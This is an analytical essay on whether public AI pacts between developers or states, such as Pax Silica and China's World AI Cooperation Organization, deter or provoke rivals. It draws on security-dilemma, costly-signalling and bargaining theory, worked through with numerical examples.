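# Whether Visible Cooperation Between AI Developers or States Deters or Provokes Rivals

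## What visible cooperation is and how a rival can respond

On 12 December 2025, the United States and a group of partner governments launched Pax Silica, an agreement to build up and protect the supply chains behind artificial intelligence (AI), from minerals to chips to data centres. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. What evidence would show that Pax Silica deterred or provoked China?

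*Visible cooperation* is any agreement on AI between developers or states, binding or not, that outsiders can see. For example, two laboratories may share computing power, several governments may agree to keep advanced chips from another government, or competitors may promise to slow down together. A *pact* is the agreement itself, which can be anything from a joint statement to a treaty or contract. A *rival* is a developer or state outside the pact that competes with its members.

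To *deter* a rival is to make it refrain from an action because it expects the action to fail or do it more harm than good. To *provoke* a rival is to make it take a hostile or competitive action it would not otherwise take. To *reassure* a rival is to convince it that one does not intend to harm it. A deterred rival may want to act as much as ever but expects to lose by acting, while a reassured rival has less reason to want to. Each term implies a cause, so showing that Pax Silica deterred China means finding something China did not do but would have done without Pax Silica.

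### Three kinds of pact

In a *pooling pact*, members share compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models), models, data or supply chains to advance faster. The founding declaration of Pax Silica, reprinted in full in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, is mostly of this kind. Its signatories encourage one another to cooperate on semiconductors, energy, minerals and "frontier foundation models" (the most capable general-purpose AI systems), and say they will try to give trusted partners access to the whole range of AI technology.

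A *denial pact* commits its members to withhold technology jointly from an outsider. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine other Pax Silica members signed the San Francisco Declaration. They agreed to work together against the theft or smuggling of AI technologies that could pose serious national security risks, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) Pooling and denial overlap in practice. The December 2025 text already included a clause on keeping sensitive technology from "countries or entities of concern", and the November 2026 one also covers shared innovation at length.

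In a *restraint pact*, the members agree to slow down, pause or limit their own AI development. An understanding that President Trump and President Xi reached in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 comes close. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But this limits how armies use AI and does not restrict AI development. Bessent also said the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

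Each kind of pact changes the race differently. Pooling speeds up the members and denial slows the rival, so a rival that is already behind has reason to dislike both, and denial leaves it less doubt about who the target is. Restraint slows the members, which may calm an outsider or give it a chance to catch up. An outsider may speed up to take that chance, or because it sees a threat in its competitors joining forces. Both responses look the same from a distance, since each involves more chips, more staff and earlier releases.

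A pact can deter, reassure or provoke a rival only if the rival knows about it. A secret pact can still strengthen its members, since pooled chips train the same models whether or not anyone knows about the pooling. But a secret pact can leak, and then it can provoke. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a leaked State Department letter that warned 35 partner countries they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives. Two days later, reporters in Beijing asked about plans for such a letter, and a foreign ministry spokesman replied that China "firmly opposes forcing countries to take sides" (Sajid, 2026, *China says nations free to choose AI models*).

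Rivals can see only part of even a public pact. The San Francisco signatories resolved to set up working groups, and Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) lists five proposed ones, including groups on supply chain cooperation and on AI security. A Chinese official can read that list but can only guess what the groups will keep out of Chinese hands. The Shenzhen understanding is even less clear, because outsiders have two descriptions of it. Bessent spoke of a human in every major military operation, while the Chinese state news agency quoted Xi on ensuring "that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi's phrase is broader and perhaps vaguer.

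### What a rival may do

A rival that learns of a pact has roughly nine options, and it can take several at once.

- *Hold back.* It drops or postpones something it had planned.
- *Match.* It does what the members did at about the same scale, for instance by answering a shared data centre with one of its own.
- *Speed up.* It spends more than it had intended, or cuts testing short to release a model sooner.
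- *Form its own group.* The World AI Cooperation Organization is the obvious candidate, with founding members that include Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, as Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) records.
- *Court the members.* It gives them reasons to be lukewarm. Within days of signing the San Francisco Declaration, Australia agreed to a bilateral AI dialogue with China, and Singapore's prime minister talked up practical AI cooperation with it, according to an editorial, The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*.
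- *Retaliate in trade.* China has the means. The Standard cites International Energy Agency data on which it is the dominant refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals.
- *Sabotage.* It damages the members' data centres or corrupts their training runs. Some strategists want this threat to be standing policy: Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, discuss a proposal under which states would answer any rival's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage.
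- *Attack.* Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of advanced AI or to deny them to a rival.
- *Ask to join.* Kazakhstan, which is a bystander in this contest, joined both groups within weeks. China could hardly do the same, since the State Department has said that no country can be a trusted partner in Pax Silica while taking a substantive part in a competing vision, according to The Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn*.

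A rival that holds back has been deterred only if it gave up its plan because it expected to fail or to lose more than it gained. If it gave up the plan because it was no longer afraid, the pact reassured it, and if it ran out of money, the pact had no effect. Any response from matching to attacking counts as provocation if the rival would not otherwise have done it. Courting Singapore and bombing a data centre can therefore both be provocation in a technical sense, though they differ enormously in how much harm they do. Asking to join is neither deterrence nor provocation.

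A rival's protest does not by itself count as provocation. The day after the San Francisco Declaration, reporters asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the declaration might affect the coming summit. According to VOA, the spokesperson objected to "closed, exclusive groupings" but said the two governments were still in touch about the meeting. The summit went ahead that Thursday.

Whether a pact deters or provokes a rival depends on the action in question. If ten countries pool their compute and spread it across ten territories, sabotaging any one site achieves much less, so a rival may abandon the idea. But the rival may also see that the ten will pull ahead of it and double its spending on chips. The pact would then have deterred sabotage and sped up the race. A better question is whether a particular pact made a particular rival more or less likely to take a particular action by some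 date. The date matters because a rival that is too weak to hit back this year may spend the year making sure it is strong enough later.

### The security dilemma, and acting early

Members of a pact generally call it defensive. When Pax Silica began, according to VOA, the State Department said its purpose was to reduce reliance on suppliers who could use that reliance as leverage, not to isolate any one country. Even if that was sincere, members whose supply chain no longer needs China can shut China out with little harm to themselves, and officials in Beijing have to plan for that whatever they think of the members' motives.

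This is the *security dilemma*, in which the steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) illustrates it with the British and German navies before the First World War. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring the British any nearer to Berlin. Grey therefore saw the British fleet as defensive, but the Germans noticed that in any quarrel it could seize their colonies and trade.

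Jervis adds that the British were half right, because the German navy was aimed at them. The dilemma explains how two sides that would both be content with the status quo can end up in an arms race, but it doesn't show that both sides are content. The Korea Times notes that President Trump has said "whoever wins AI, wins", and a Chinese planner who takes him at his word can feel threatened without misunderstanding him.

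Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends mostly on how much a state loses if it cooperates and its rival does not. A state that would be ruined has to react to the first ambiguous sign of a threat, while one that could bear the loss can wait and see, and need not match every move. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of upheavals on the Continent because it was an island with stable politics. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and could not, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs. Americans debating a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb also disagreed about how much their country stood to lose. Opponents thought its margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Russian lead, while advocates thought a Russian lead meant near-certain catastrophe.

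A rival's response depends on how vulnerable its decision makers feel, which can differ from how vulnerable they are. With AI, that feeling rests to an unusual degree on opinion. A government that thinks it can make up a lag of a few months may ignore a pooling pact, while one that thinks the first country past some threshold will stay ahead for good will think the same pact too dangerous to ignore. The security dilemma also persists if the pact's members become so strong that nobody can hurt them. Jervis argues that overwhelming strength gives a state a base from which to exploit others, so the others arm.

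A frightened rival may also act sooner than it otherwise would. *Preventive action* is acting now because one expects to be in a worse position later. *Pre-emptive action* is acting first because one expects the other side to act very soon. Levy drew this distinction for wars in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* and sharpened it in *Preventive War*. Pre-emptors do not want a war but feel they have no choice, whereas preventers want one now to avoid the risk of fighting on worse terms later. His example from 1914 is relevant here because the German generals feared a partnership. They were confident that they could beat Russia alone for years to come, but thought that by 1917 they might not be able to beat Russia and France together.

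Both preventive and pre-emptive action can be taken without military force. A government acts preventively if it expects a denial pact to take effect in six months and buys all the chips it can in the meantime. A company acts pre-emptively if it hears that two competitors will release a joint model next week and puts out its own unfinished one this week. Levy keeps the term "preventive war" for military force but notes that a declining state can pursue the same aim through covert action, arms, allies or economic revival. Most of the nine responses fit one of those categories.

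The dilemma also makes it harder to deter a rival by threat alone, because a threat that discourages one action adds to the fear that drives others. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay critical of the sabotage proposal, suggests mutual restraint and assurance instead of threats of attack.

### The missing comparison

A pact's effect on a rival is the difference between what the rival did and what it would have done without the pact. Researchers can observe only what the rival did.

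Pax Silica cannot have caused China's proposal for the World AI Cooperation Organization, even though the organisation was founded seven months after Pax Silica and looks like a reply to it. Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025, more than four months before Pax Silica existed, as China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported at the time. China had already put forward a global initiative on AI governance in 2023 and a plan for helping poorer countries build AI capacity in 2024, so an organisation was a natural next step. Pax Silica may still have hurried the signing, pushed hesitant countries to join or, given the State Department's warnings, kept some away. To tell which, one would need to know how many countries would have signed without Pax Silica.

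Governments also sign pacts when a rival already worries them, and NE Global names China's weight in critical minerals, rare earths and chip supply chains as a central driver of Pax Silica. Hostile acts would therefore follow many pacts even if the pacts had no effect. Pacts also coincide with other measures. One day after the San Francisco Declaration, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent, so any Chinese countermeasure that winter could be a response to either. Bessent says Chinese buyers are ordering few of the Nvidia chips they can still buy because China is building its own. China might be speeding up its chip development in response to Pax Silica, but US export controls and China's ambitions in chips both predate it.

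Simply counting events after pacts will also overstate provocation and understate deterrence. Provocation results in factories, summits and angry statements that can be counted, but when deterrence works, nothing happens. If a rival calls off an act of sabotage, there is no more about it in the newspapers than if nobody had planned it.

Formal models can show which responses follow from stated assumptions about what a rival wants and knows. Experiments that randomly assign scenarios can compare responses with and without visible cooperation, but only for the people or AI systems taking part. Statistics on military alliances can show what has tended to follow pacts across many cases, but they only partly correct for who signs and when. The histories of particular states and companies can show the order of events and sometimes the motives, but not what would have happened if nobody had signed.

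## When a public commitment is believed, and what the rival learns from it

If ten governments announce that they will build a data centre together and retaliate jointly against anyone who sabotages it, a rival has to judge whether they mean it. The announcement alone does not settle this, because governments with no intention of retaliating would also gain from making it. Political scientists and economists treat this as a problem of *signalling*, in which a party that means what it says has to do something a bluffer would not copy. The usual answer is a *costly signal*, an act that reveals a party's intentions because a party with other intentions would lose too much by doing it.

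### The price that keeps bluffers out

Suppose convincing the rival is worth 10 to members who are serious about retaliating, because they expect to rely on the pact for years, and 4 to bluffers, who only want the rival to hesitate for a few months. If the burden of joining is 6 for both, serious members come out 4 ahead and bluffers 2 behind, so only serious members join. A rival that knows these figures can conclude from the signatures that the threat is real.

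The signal works when its cost *c* is more than a bluffer gains from convincing the rival but no more than a serious party gains, which here means 4 < *c* ≤ 10. If *c* is 3, bluffers join too, and the rival learns nothing from the signatures. If *c* is 12, nobody joins, and the rival cannot tell serious governments from bluffers.

A free statement has a *c* of zero, so serious members, who gain 10, and bluffers, who gain 4, would both make it. A rival that hears it should therefore believe exactly what it believed before, which is why joint declarations are commonly seen as cheap talk.

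Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010) gives a reason to doubt that view. In his model, a threatened state can back down or stand firm, but it can also find new allies, build arms, mobilise or strike first, and anyone who makes a threat has to consider those reactions. Suppose the members declare that they will cut off the rival's chips, and the rival responds by stockpiling and finding other suppliers, so that the members lose 6 in sales and leverage. A bluffer with only 4 to gain would not make that declaration. The members lose nothing directly by making it, but they do lose from the rival's reaction, so the declaration can change what the rival believes. The model also implies that resolved states sometimes decline to reveal their intentions even where doing so would avoid a war.

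A threat can therefore be credible because of the trouble it will cause the party making it, so the same words may both convince a rival and provoke it. A declaration of goodwill lacks this source of credibility because it doesn't invite retaliation.

### Sinking costs and tying hands

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can *sink costs* by spending money at the outset that they can't recover whatever happens next, for example by mobilising troops. Or they can *tie their hands* by creating a penalty that they face only if they fail to follow through. The standard example is a public promise that voters will punish them for breaking.

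Tying hands leaves serious members much better off. In the example above, they gave up 6 to convince the rival. If they instead accept a penalty of 6 for backing down, they keep the full 10, because they never back down. A bluffer gains 4 and loses 6 when the rival tests it. But the rival may never test it. If the chance of a test is one half, a penalty of 6 reduces the bluffer's average payoff by only 3, so bluffing is still worthwhile. The penalty would have to exceed 8 to deter bluffing, and serious members can agree to that without losing anything.

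In the equilibrium of Fearon's game model (where no player could do better by changing its own strategy alone), leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, meaning they never send it and then fail to respond to a challenge. They do better on average by tying their hands, but this creates a greater risk of war, because leaders who have made retreat painful will fight over some disputes they would otherwise have let go. A pact can carry the same danger. If ten governments have staked their reputations on a chip embargo, they will find it hard to drop when the rival stops exporting minerals to them, even if they all want to.

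A serious party loses nothing by tying its hands, so it should accept the largest penalty for backing down that it can find, and a rival should read anything smaller as a sign of weakness. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, credits this argument to Fearon. But half-measures are common, and Fearon himself found them puzzling. Benson, in *Constructing International Security*, counts 259 alliances between 1816 and 2000 that aimed to deter threats to an ally. Only 74 promised help in all circumstances, 139 promised it if an outsider started the conflict, and 46 left members free to stay out.

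Benson's explanation is *moral hazard*: an ally that is sure of protection takes more risks with the enemy. In 1954 the United States signed a treaty that plainly covered Taiwan and the Pescadores islands but was vague about the small islands just off the Chinese coast. Officials feared that Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader on Taiwan, would use a firm pledge to draw them into a war with the mainland. In an AI pact, a small member that is sure of its partners may impose export bans on a rival that it would never have risked alone, and the rival will probably blame all the members. Members may keep the terms vague to prevent this or because they are not serious about the pact, and the two cases look alike from outside.

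### What different AI commitments cost

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two types of cost differ both in when the sender incurs them and in whether they depend on what it does later. The sender incurs sunk costs now, whatever it does later, but incurs tied-hands costs later and only if it breaks its word. Quek adds the two remaining combinations. The sender incurs *installment costs* in the future, whatever it does. It incurs *reducible costs* now, but can recover some of them by carrying out its threat or promise.

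| | Cost falls whatever the sender does later | Cost depends on whether the sender keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost falls now** | *Sunk*: money already spent on a joint data centre | *Reducible*: mineral refineries that would make a later embargo cheaper |
| **Cost falls later** | *Installment*: running costs, on-site inspectors | *Tied hands*: damages for breaking a model-access contract |

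Most real signals, including the joint data centre, mix these types. Quek distinguishes the cost of building a nuclear base abroad from the cost of running it, and adds that a state that has only announced a base has no sunk costs yet. It has promised to pay in installments and may stop, so the promise needs something else to make it credible, such as a penalty for stopping. The same is true of a data centre that has only been announced.

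Even a finished data centre is a weak signal of commitment if it makes money. If the members recover 5 of their 6 by renting out capacity, the net cost falls to 1, and bluffers will join too. Fearon's definition of a pure sunk cost also excludes anything that changes the value of fighting relative to giving in, and a data centre that trains better models may well change it, as a mobilised army does. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, notes that mobilisation both sinks costs and ties hands, because the state pays for it whether or not it fights and it raises the chance of winning. Once a model includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible in equilibrium. So a rival can learn less about the members' resolve from a data centre that is a better investment, and has more reason to fear their strength.

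Pact members are more likely to send reducible-cost signals by accident than any other type. Quek's examples come from crises in which a government lowered its own costs of war without improving its odds of winning. When President Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba in October 1962, he also evacuated the families of American personnel at the Guantanamo base. Soviet military intelligence then reported that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties, and that report was among the key intelligence Khrushchev received right before he wrote to propose a settlement. Quek's survey experiments suggest that costs of this kind add credibility even when they are small. If members of Pax Silica build their own mineral refineries for the sake of independence, officials in Beijing may also see the refineries as part of the cost of an embargo, paid in advance.

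A contract on model access ties the partners' hands mostly toward each other. A laboratory that cuts off its partner's access owes the partner damages, so outsiders can expect the partnership to last. The rival cannot sue over the contract and learns little from it about how the partners will treat outsiders. On-site inspectors are an installment cost, since the members give up some secrecy for as long as the inspectors stay. Expelling them would also be a public act that hurts the members. Signatories of a non-binding declaration risk only their reputations.

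*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a study by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies the four mechanisms to AI. In one of its cases, the AI company Anthropic kept its chatbot Claude off the market until another company had released something comparable. The study treats the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost that lent weight to its talk of safety. But Anthropic explained the delay in the middle of a long document on its website, and hardly anyone noticed. OpenAI published a frank account of the risks of its GPT-4 model, at some cost in time, money and reputation, but its earlier launch of ChatGPT had already set off a rush among competitors that drew attention away from the message.

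Another weakness of the Claude case as a signal is that competitors did not know how much revenue Anthropic was forgoing or whether the product was ready to sell. The separation condition assumes that a rival knows roughly what the signal cost and what a bluffer and a serious party each stood to gain, but companies routinely hide all three.

### One signature, two beliefs

Few signals perfectly separate serious coalitions from bluffers, so a rival that sees a signature usually becomes more confident rather than certain. How much more confident depends on how likely each type was to sign. Suppose the rival starts out 40% confident that the members are serious, and thinks serious members would sign with probability 0.9 and bluffers with probability 0.3. Out of 100 such coalitions, 40 are serious and 36 of those sign, while 60 are bluffing and 18 of those sign. Serious coalitions account for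 36 of the 54 signatures, so seeing a signature raises the rival's confidence from 40% to about 67%.

The rival also wants to know whether the members intend to harm it. Say it starts with a belief of 0.3 that they are hostile, and that the pact is exclusive, meaning that the rival cannot join. Hostile members would sign such a pact with probability 0.9 and purely defensive ones with probability 0.5. Now 27 of the 30 hostile coalitions sign and 35 of the 70 defensive ones, so the belief that the members are hostile rises to 27/62, or 0.44. (The two examples imply slightly different overall chances of a signature, 0.54 and 0.62. A single model that combined them would give the same qualitative result, provided seriousness and hostility each make signing likelier.)

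So one signature raises both beliefs, and because they affect different decisions, the same pact can deter sabotage and provoke a race. Suppose the rival would gain 5 from sabotage if the members let it pass and lose 5 if they retaliated. When its belief that they are serious rises from 0.4 to 0.67, the average value of sabotage falls from 1 to about −1.7, and the rival drops the idea. Suppose also that a crash programme to build more compute costs 4 and would avert a loss of 10 if the members turned out to be hostile. When the rival's belief that they are hostile rises from 0.3 to 0.44, the expected loss rises from 3 to 4.4, and the programme becomes worthwhile.

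The example also suggests that exclusive pacts mostly provoke rivals that are undecided about whether the members are hostile. A rival launches the crash programme once its belief in the members' hostility passes 0.4. A trusting rival that started at 0.05 would move only to about 0.09 and do nothing. A rival that started at 0.7 was already racing, so its later efforts are not evidence that the pact provoked it.

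However, DiGiuseppe and Shea (2021) found that rivals of America's allies tend to spend less on their militaries when strong signals of American support accompany the alliance commitment. The signals may have deterred those rivals by convincing them that they could not win an arms race, or Washington may have been readier to back allies whose rivals were already spending less. The finding is a correlation, and it concerns protection from attack more than competition for technological leadership.

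A public commitment can also provoke a rival without changing its beliefs. The dissertation *Tying The Adversary's Hands* argues that international relations has no coherent theory of provocation, and that scholars rely on intuition or on explanations developed for other purposes, such as accidents and imperfect signalling. As its title suggests, a public affront may force the other side's leaders to respond. They can understand exactly what a pact means and still have to answer it because of public opinion at home.

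### Why goodwill is harder to prove than resolve

A signal can deter a rival only if an irresolute party would be unwilling to send it, and can reassure a rival only if a hostile party would be unwilling to send it. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that two trustworthy parties can reassure each other if trustworthy parties are willing to take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones are. He applied his model to Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, who announced in December 1988 that the Soviet army would cut half a million troops whether or not the West did the same, which a leader planning to invade western Europe would hardly have done.

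However much a coalition's members spend on a joint data centre, the spending cannot show that they mean no harm, because a hostile coalition gains more from being trusted than a defensive one does. Suppose that getting the rival to relax is worth 10 to a defensive coalition, which can then spend less on arms. It is worth 14 to a hostile coalition, which also saves on arms and faces a less well-prepared victim. If both had to make the same sacrifice, it would have to be more than 14 to put off the hostile coalition and no more than 10 for the defensive one to accept it, which is impossible. An equal sacrifice can make a threat believable because the party that means it has more to gain. To reassure a rival, a coalition has to do something that would hurt a hostile coalition much more than a defensive one, such as giving up a capability that is useful mainly for attack. If the hostile coalition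 would lose 16 by doing so and the defensive one 5, only the defensive one will do it.

Reassuring acts usually hurt honest senders as well. Evan Montgomery argues in *Breaking Out of the Security Dilemma* (2006) that a hostile state could also make any gesture small enough to be safe, while a gesture large enough to convince leaves a well-meaning state exposed if it has misjudged its rival. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in the laboratory, describe a more hopeful school of thought, which holds that well-meaning states should always be able to find a signal between these extremes.

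Yoder's 2026 article gives three reasons why that is harder than it sounds, and each applies to AI. One is that cooperation from a weak but growing state reveals little about its intentions, because a hostile state in that position would also behave well until it no longer had to. American observers had this problem with China in the early 2000s. A pooling pact necessarily creates the same problem for rivals, since its members expect to pull ahead. A hostile coalition that wanted three years without interference would also promise to share the benefits of AI later. Threats don't have this problem, because a state that is willing to fight now will be more willing once it is stronger.

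The second is the one Montgomery raised. Yoder adds that an arms control agreement reassures the other side only if its terms favour the other side, since a hostile state would also sign one that favoured itself. To reassure China, American laboratories would have to slow down more than their Chinese competitors did, which would leave them exposed to everyone else. Developers also lack an obvious equivalent of the purely defensive weapon, because a model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for an attacker.

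Yoder's third obstacle is ambiguity about the issue at stake. When a state cooperates on one matter, its rival has to guess whether that reveals anything about its intentions on the matters the rival cares about most. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI may show that both governments fear accidents, but it shows much less about their intentions in the race to build better models.

Public opinion is also less effective at enforcing promises of restraint. Yoder cites experiments in which voters punished leaders less for breaking an assurance to an adversary than for breaking a threat, or did not punish them at all. A president who lifts a chip embargo after promising to keep it looks weak, while one who abandons a joint slowdown with China can present that as toughness. Jervis also noted that decision makers cannot bind their successors. A public restraint pact therefore probably binds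 its members less than an equally public denial pact.

### Terms that could both deter and reassure

Yoder points out that deterrence needs some reassurance. The bargaining theorist Thomas Schelling observed that "stop or I'll shoot" works only with an implied promise not to shoot someone who stops, because otherwise the target has no reason to comply. A denial pact with no stated end has this defect, since a rival that expects the embargo to continue whatever it does may as well race. The members could instead say which conduct would end the embargo and accept a penalty if they keep it in place after the rival complies.

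*Open membership* is the simplest way to change what a rival infers from a signature. A coalition that wants to dominate a rival has a strong reason to keep it out, while a defensive one has less to lose by admitting it. In the earlier example, the rival put the chance of hostility at 0.3. If the pact is open and only 30% of hostile coalitions would now sign it, against the same 50% of defensive ones, the rival's belief that the coalition is hostile falls to 0.20 instead of rising to 0.44. This works only if the rival could accept the offer, and the State Department's terms for Pax Silica in effect rule China out. Openness also weakens deterrence, since a rival may join to learn the members' secrets or slow them down.

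*Inspection by outsiders* could make a rival more likely to believe that a joint project is real and less likely to believe that it is hostile. Inspectors who count the chips in a joint data centre confirm that the members have really built it, which a bluffer would not have done. If they can also check what the members train there, they can report that nobody is building weapons. Hostile members would lose the secrecy they need, but honest members would also take a risk, because inspectors learn the layout of the site and perhaps something about the models, which would be useful to a saboteur.

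Under a *cap on pooled compute*, the members agree not to pool more than a fixed amount. Benson and Smith (2021) argue in *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation* that new alliances rarely provoke preventive wars, even though they can shift the balance of power, because allies appease the common enemy with concessions. In their account, such bargains are possible only if the alliance's power, or the speed at which it takes effect, is limited. A cap gives up the extra compute that a hostile coalition would want most. It need not weaken deterrence against sabotage, which depends on how many sites would survive an attack and whether the members would retaliate. But it makes it harder to persuade the rival that the race is lost. A rival has no reason to believe in a cap that nobody checks, so caps depend on inspection.

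The conditions that trigger a pact's obligations also matter. Benson's *Unpacking Alliances* finds that alliances promising help only if an adversary attacks are associated with modestly fewer conflicts, while those that permit pre-emptive defence can be associated with more violent ones. By analogy, AI developers might agree to pool their compute only if a rival crosses a stated threshold, such as a limit on the size of a training run. The rival could then avoid the pooling by staying below the threshold, if it knows what the threshold is and trusts the members not to pool their compute anyway.

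## Why a pact can lead a rival to act before it takes effect

Signals help a rival that is unsure what a pact's members want. But even a rival that knows exactly what they want, and that none of them plans to attack it, can have a reason to move against the pact before it takes effect. Once the pact has made its members stronger, they will be able to demand better terms on whatever the two sides bargain over, from chip supplies to disputed territory. They may sincerely promise not to use that advantage, but nobody can hold them to the promise, and they will gain by breaking it later. Bargaining theorists call this a *commitment problem*. Both sides would prefer a deal to a conflict, but the side about to grow stronger cannot bind itself to keep the deal.

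Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), showed that an expected shift in power can make war rational even when both sides agree about who is stronger and understand each other's motives. The declining state attacks because it fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime, not because it expects to be attacked later. In 1914, German and Austrian leaders feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and endanger the stability of Austria-Hungary, even without a war. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but the promise would not have been credible because a stronger Russia would have been tempted to push anyway. Fearon doesn't claim that this alone caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and he concludes that the preventive motive made them more willing to take the risk.

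### When acting early pays

Suppose a rival and the members of a pact divide a prize every year, and that the prize stands for whatever leadership in AI brings. The rival can fight over it now or wait for the pact to take effect. Fearon's condition for fighting, rearranged to show the rival's own chances, is

*p* − *c* > (1 − *d*) + *d*(*q* − *c*)

The left side is what the rival can expect from fighting now. Its chance of prevailing today is *p*, prevailing wins it the prize for good, and *c* is the cost of the conflict as a share of the prize. The right side is the most it can expect from waiting. The rival puts a weight of *d*, a number between 0 and 1, on the future and 1 − *d* on the current year. The members can offer it at most the whole prize this year, which is worth 1 − *d*. After the pact takes effect, its chance of prevailing is *q*. From then on the members need to leave it only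 *q* − *c* a year, just enough that it would gain nothing by fighting.

Let *p* be 0.6, *c* 0.1 and *d* 0.9. Fighting now is worth 0.5 to the rival, and waiting is worth at most 0.01 + 0.9*q*, so the rival acts if the pact would cut its chance of winning (*q*) to below about 0.54. If the pact would cut *q* to 0.5, waiting is worth only 0.46, even if the members concede everything to the rival for a year.

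In Fearon's model, a drop of six percentage points is enough to cause a conflict because the members dictate the terms once they are stronger, and keep everything that both sides save by not fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, instead considers the most the members could credibly promise, which is everything above what they could get for themselves by fighting. Bargaining then fails only if power shifts by more from one period to the next than a conflict would waste. If the members would also lose 0.1 by fighting, the rival can hope for up to *q* + 0.1 a year after the pact instead of *q* − 0.1, and the threshold falls from 0.54 to about 0.34. Between those two figures, the rival's choice depends on how generous it expects the members to be. Below 0.34, no promise that the members would have reason to keep can hold it back.

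A high enough cost of conflict, *c*, can also keep the rival from acting, whatever the pact does. The members cannot take more than the whole prize, so *q* − *c* counts as zero when negative, and the rival acts only if *p* − *c* is more than 1 − *d*. With the same *p* and *d*, the rival never acts if *c* is 0.5 or more.

The result assumes that both sides know all the figures, and that fighting would settle the matter for good and stop the pact from taking effect. The prize must also be something the members can hand over, and the rival must be indifferent between half the prize for certain and an even chance of all of it. For AI, the weakest assumption is probably that one conflict settles the matter.

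### Taking the change more slowly

The members can remove the incentive to attack early by phasing the pact in. Suppose they cut the rival's chances from 0.6 to 0.55 in the first year and to 0.5 in the second. At first, fighting is worth 0.5 to the rival and waiting up to 0.505 (0.1 plus 0.9 times 0.45), so it waits. A year later, fighting is worth 0.45 and waiting up to 0.46, so it waits again. The rival ends up with the same chances as under a one-step pact, but it would not have gained by attacking at any point.

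Under the phased pact, the members have to leave the rival 95% of the prize in the first year and 90% in the second before they can take 60% for themselves. The pact is still better for them than a conflict at the start, which would have been worth 0.3 to them instead of 0.5.

Phasing in the pact makes the rival less keen to act early because it spreads the change over a longer time. Splitting a one-year change into two half-yearly steps leaves the rival as keen to act as before, since half a year of concessions is worth only about half as much. With these figures, the members can cut the rival's chances by about 0.056 in the first year, however many steps they use. But *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin, 2017) models changes over many periods and finds that a relatively slow but persistent shift can also cause a preventive war, sometimes after a delay. A timetable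 with a visible end is therefore probably safer than an equally slow one without an end.

Members can break a timetable, as they can any other promise. Once the first stage has strengthened them, they may decide to hurry the second. The rival has more reason to believe a slow schedule if something other than goodwill keeps it slow, such as the years it takes to build a power station. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) points out that rising states often limit their own future strength to prevent this problem, by creating demilitarised zones or abandoning arms programmes.

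### Why new alliances rarely start wars

Military alliances can shift power as much as almost anything else states do, and their targets usually know about them in advance. Yet Benson and Smith examined the wars from 1817 to 2007 and found little evidence that states started any of them to prevent an alliance. They explain that allies make concessions to the common enemy and limit the alliance's power or speed. This explanation rests on a model in which two prospective allies try in each period to bring an alliance into force and succeed with probability *r*. If they fail, the enemy can attack before they try again.

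As *r* rises, the danger can jump from zero and then fall. Suppose, as before, that the alliance would cut the value of fighting for the enemy from 0.5 to 0.4, with *d* at 0.9. If *r* is no more than about 0.56, the allies can offer enough in the meantime to keep the peace. If *r* is 0.6, they can't, and the enemy attacks whenever an attempt fails, so the chance of war is 40%. If *r* is 0.9, the chance is only 10%, because the alliance will probably be in force before the enemy can do anything. Allies who cannot form the alliance very quickly are therefore often better off forming it slowly. Because the enemy accepts the new balance once the alliance is in force, any extra danger would come around the time of formation. This could help reconcile studies that find alliances deter war with others that find more war in the years around their formation.

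Benson and Smith's main example of a peaceful bargain is Germany's reunification in 1990. In February of that year, Mikhail Gorbachev, who had about 400,000 troops in East Germany, said that a united Germany in NATO was incompatible with Soviet aims. The Western side then agreed to limit NATO forces and nuclear weapons in the east and to give the Soviet troops longer to leave. Chancellor Helmut Kohl capped the German army at 370,000, and Germany lent Moscow a great deal of money. According to Benson and Smith, Gorbachev's memoirs treat the limits as key to the settlement. But he had also repeatedly resisted pressure from his own military to act, so smaller concessions might have been enough.

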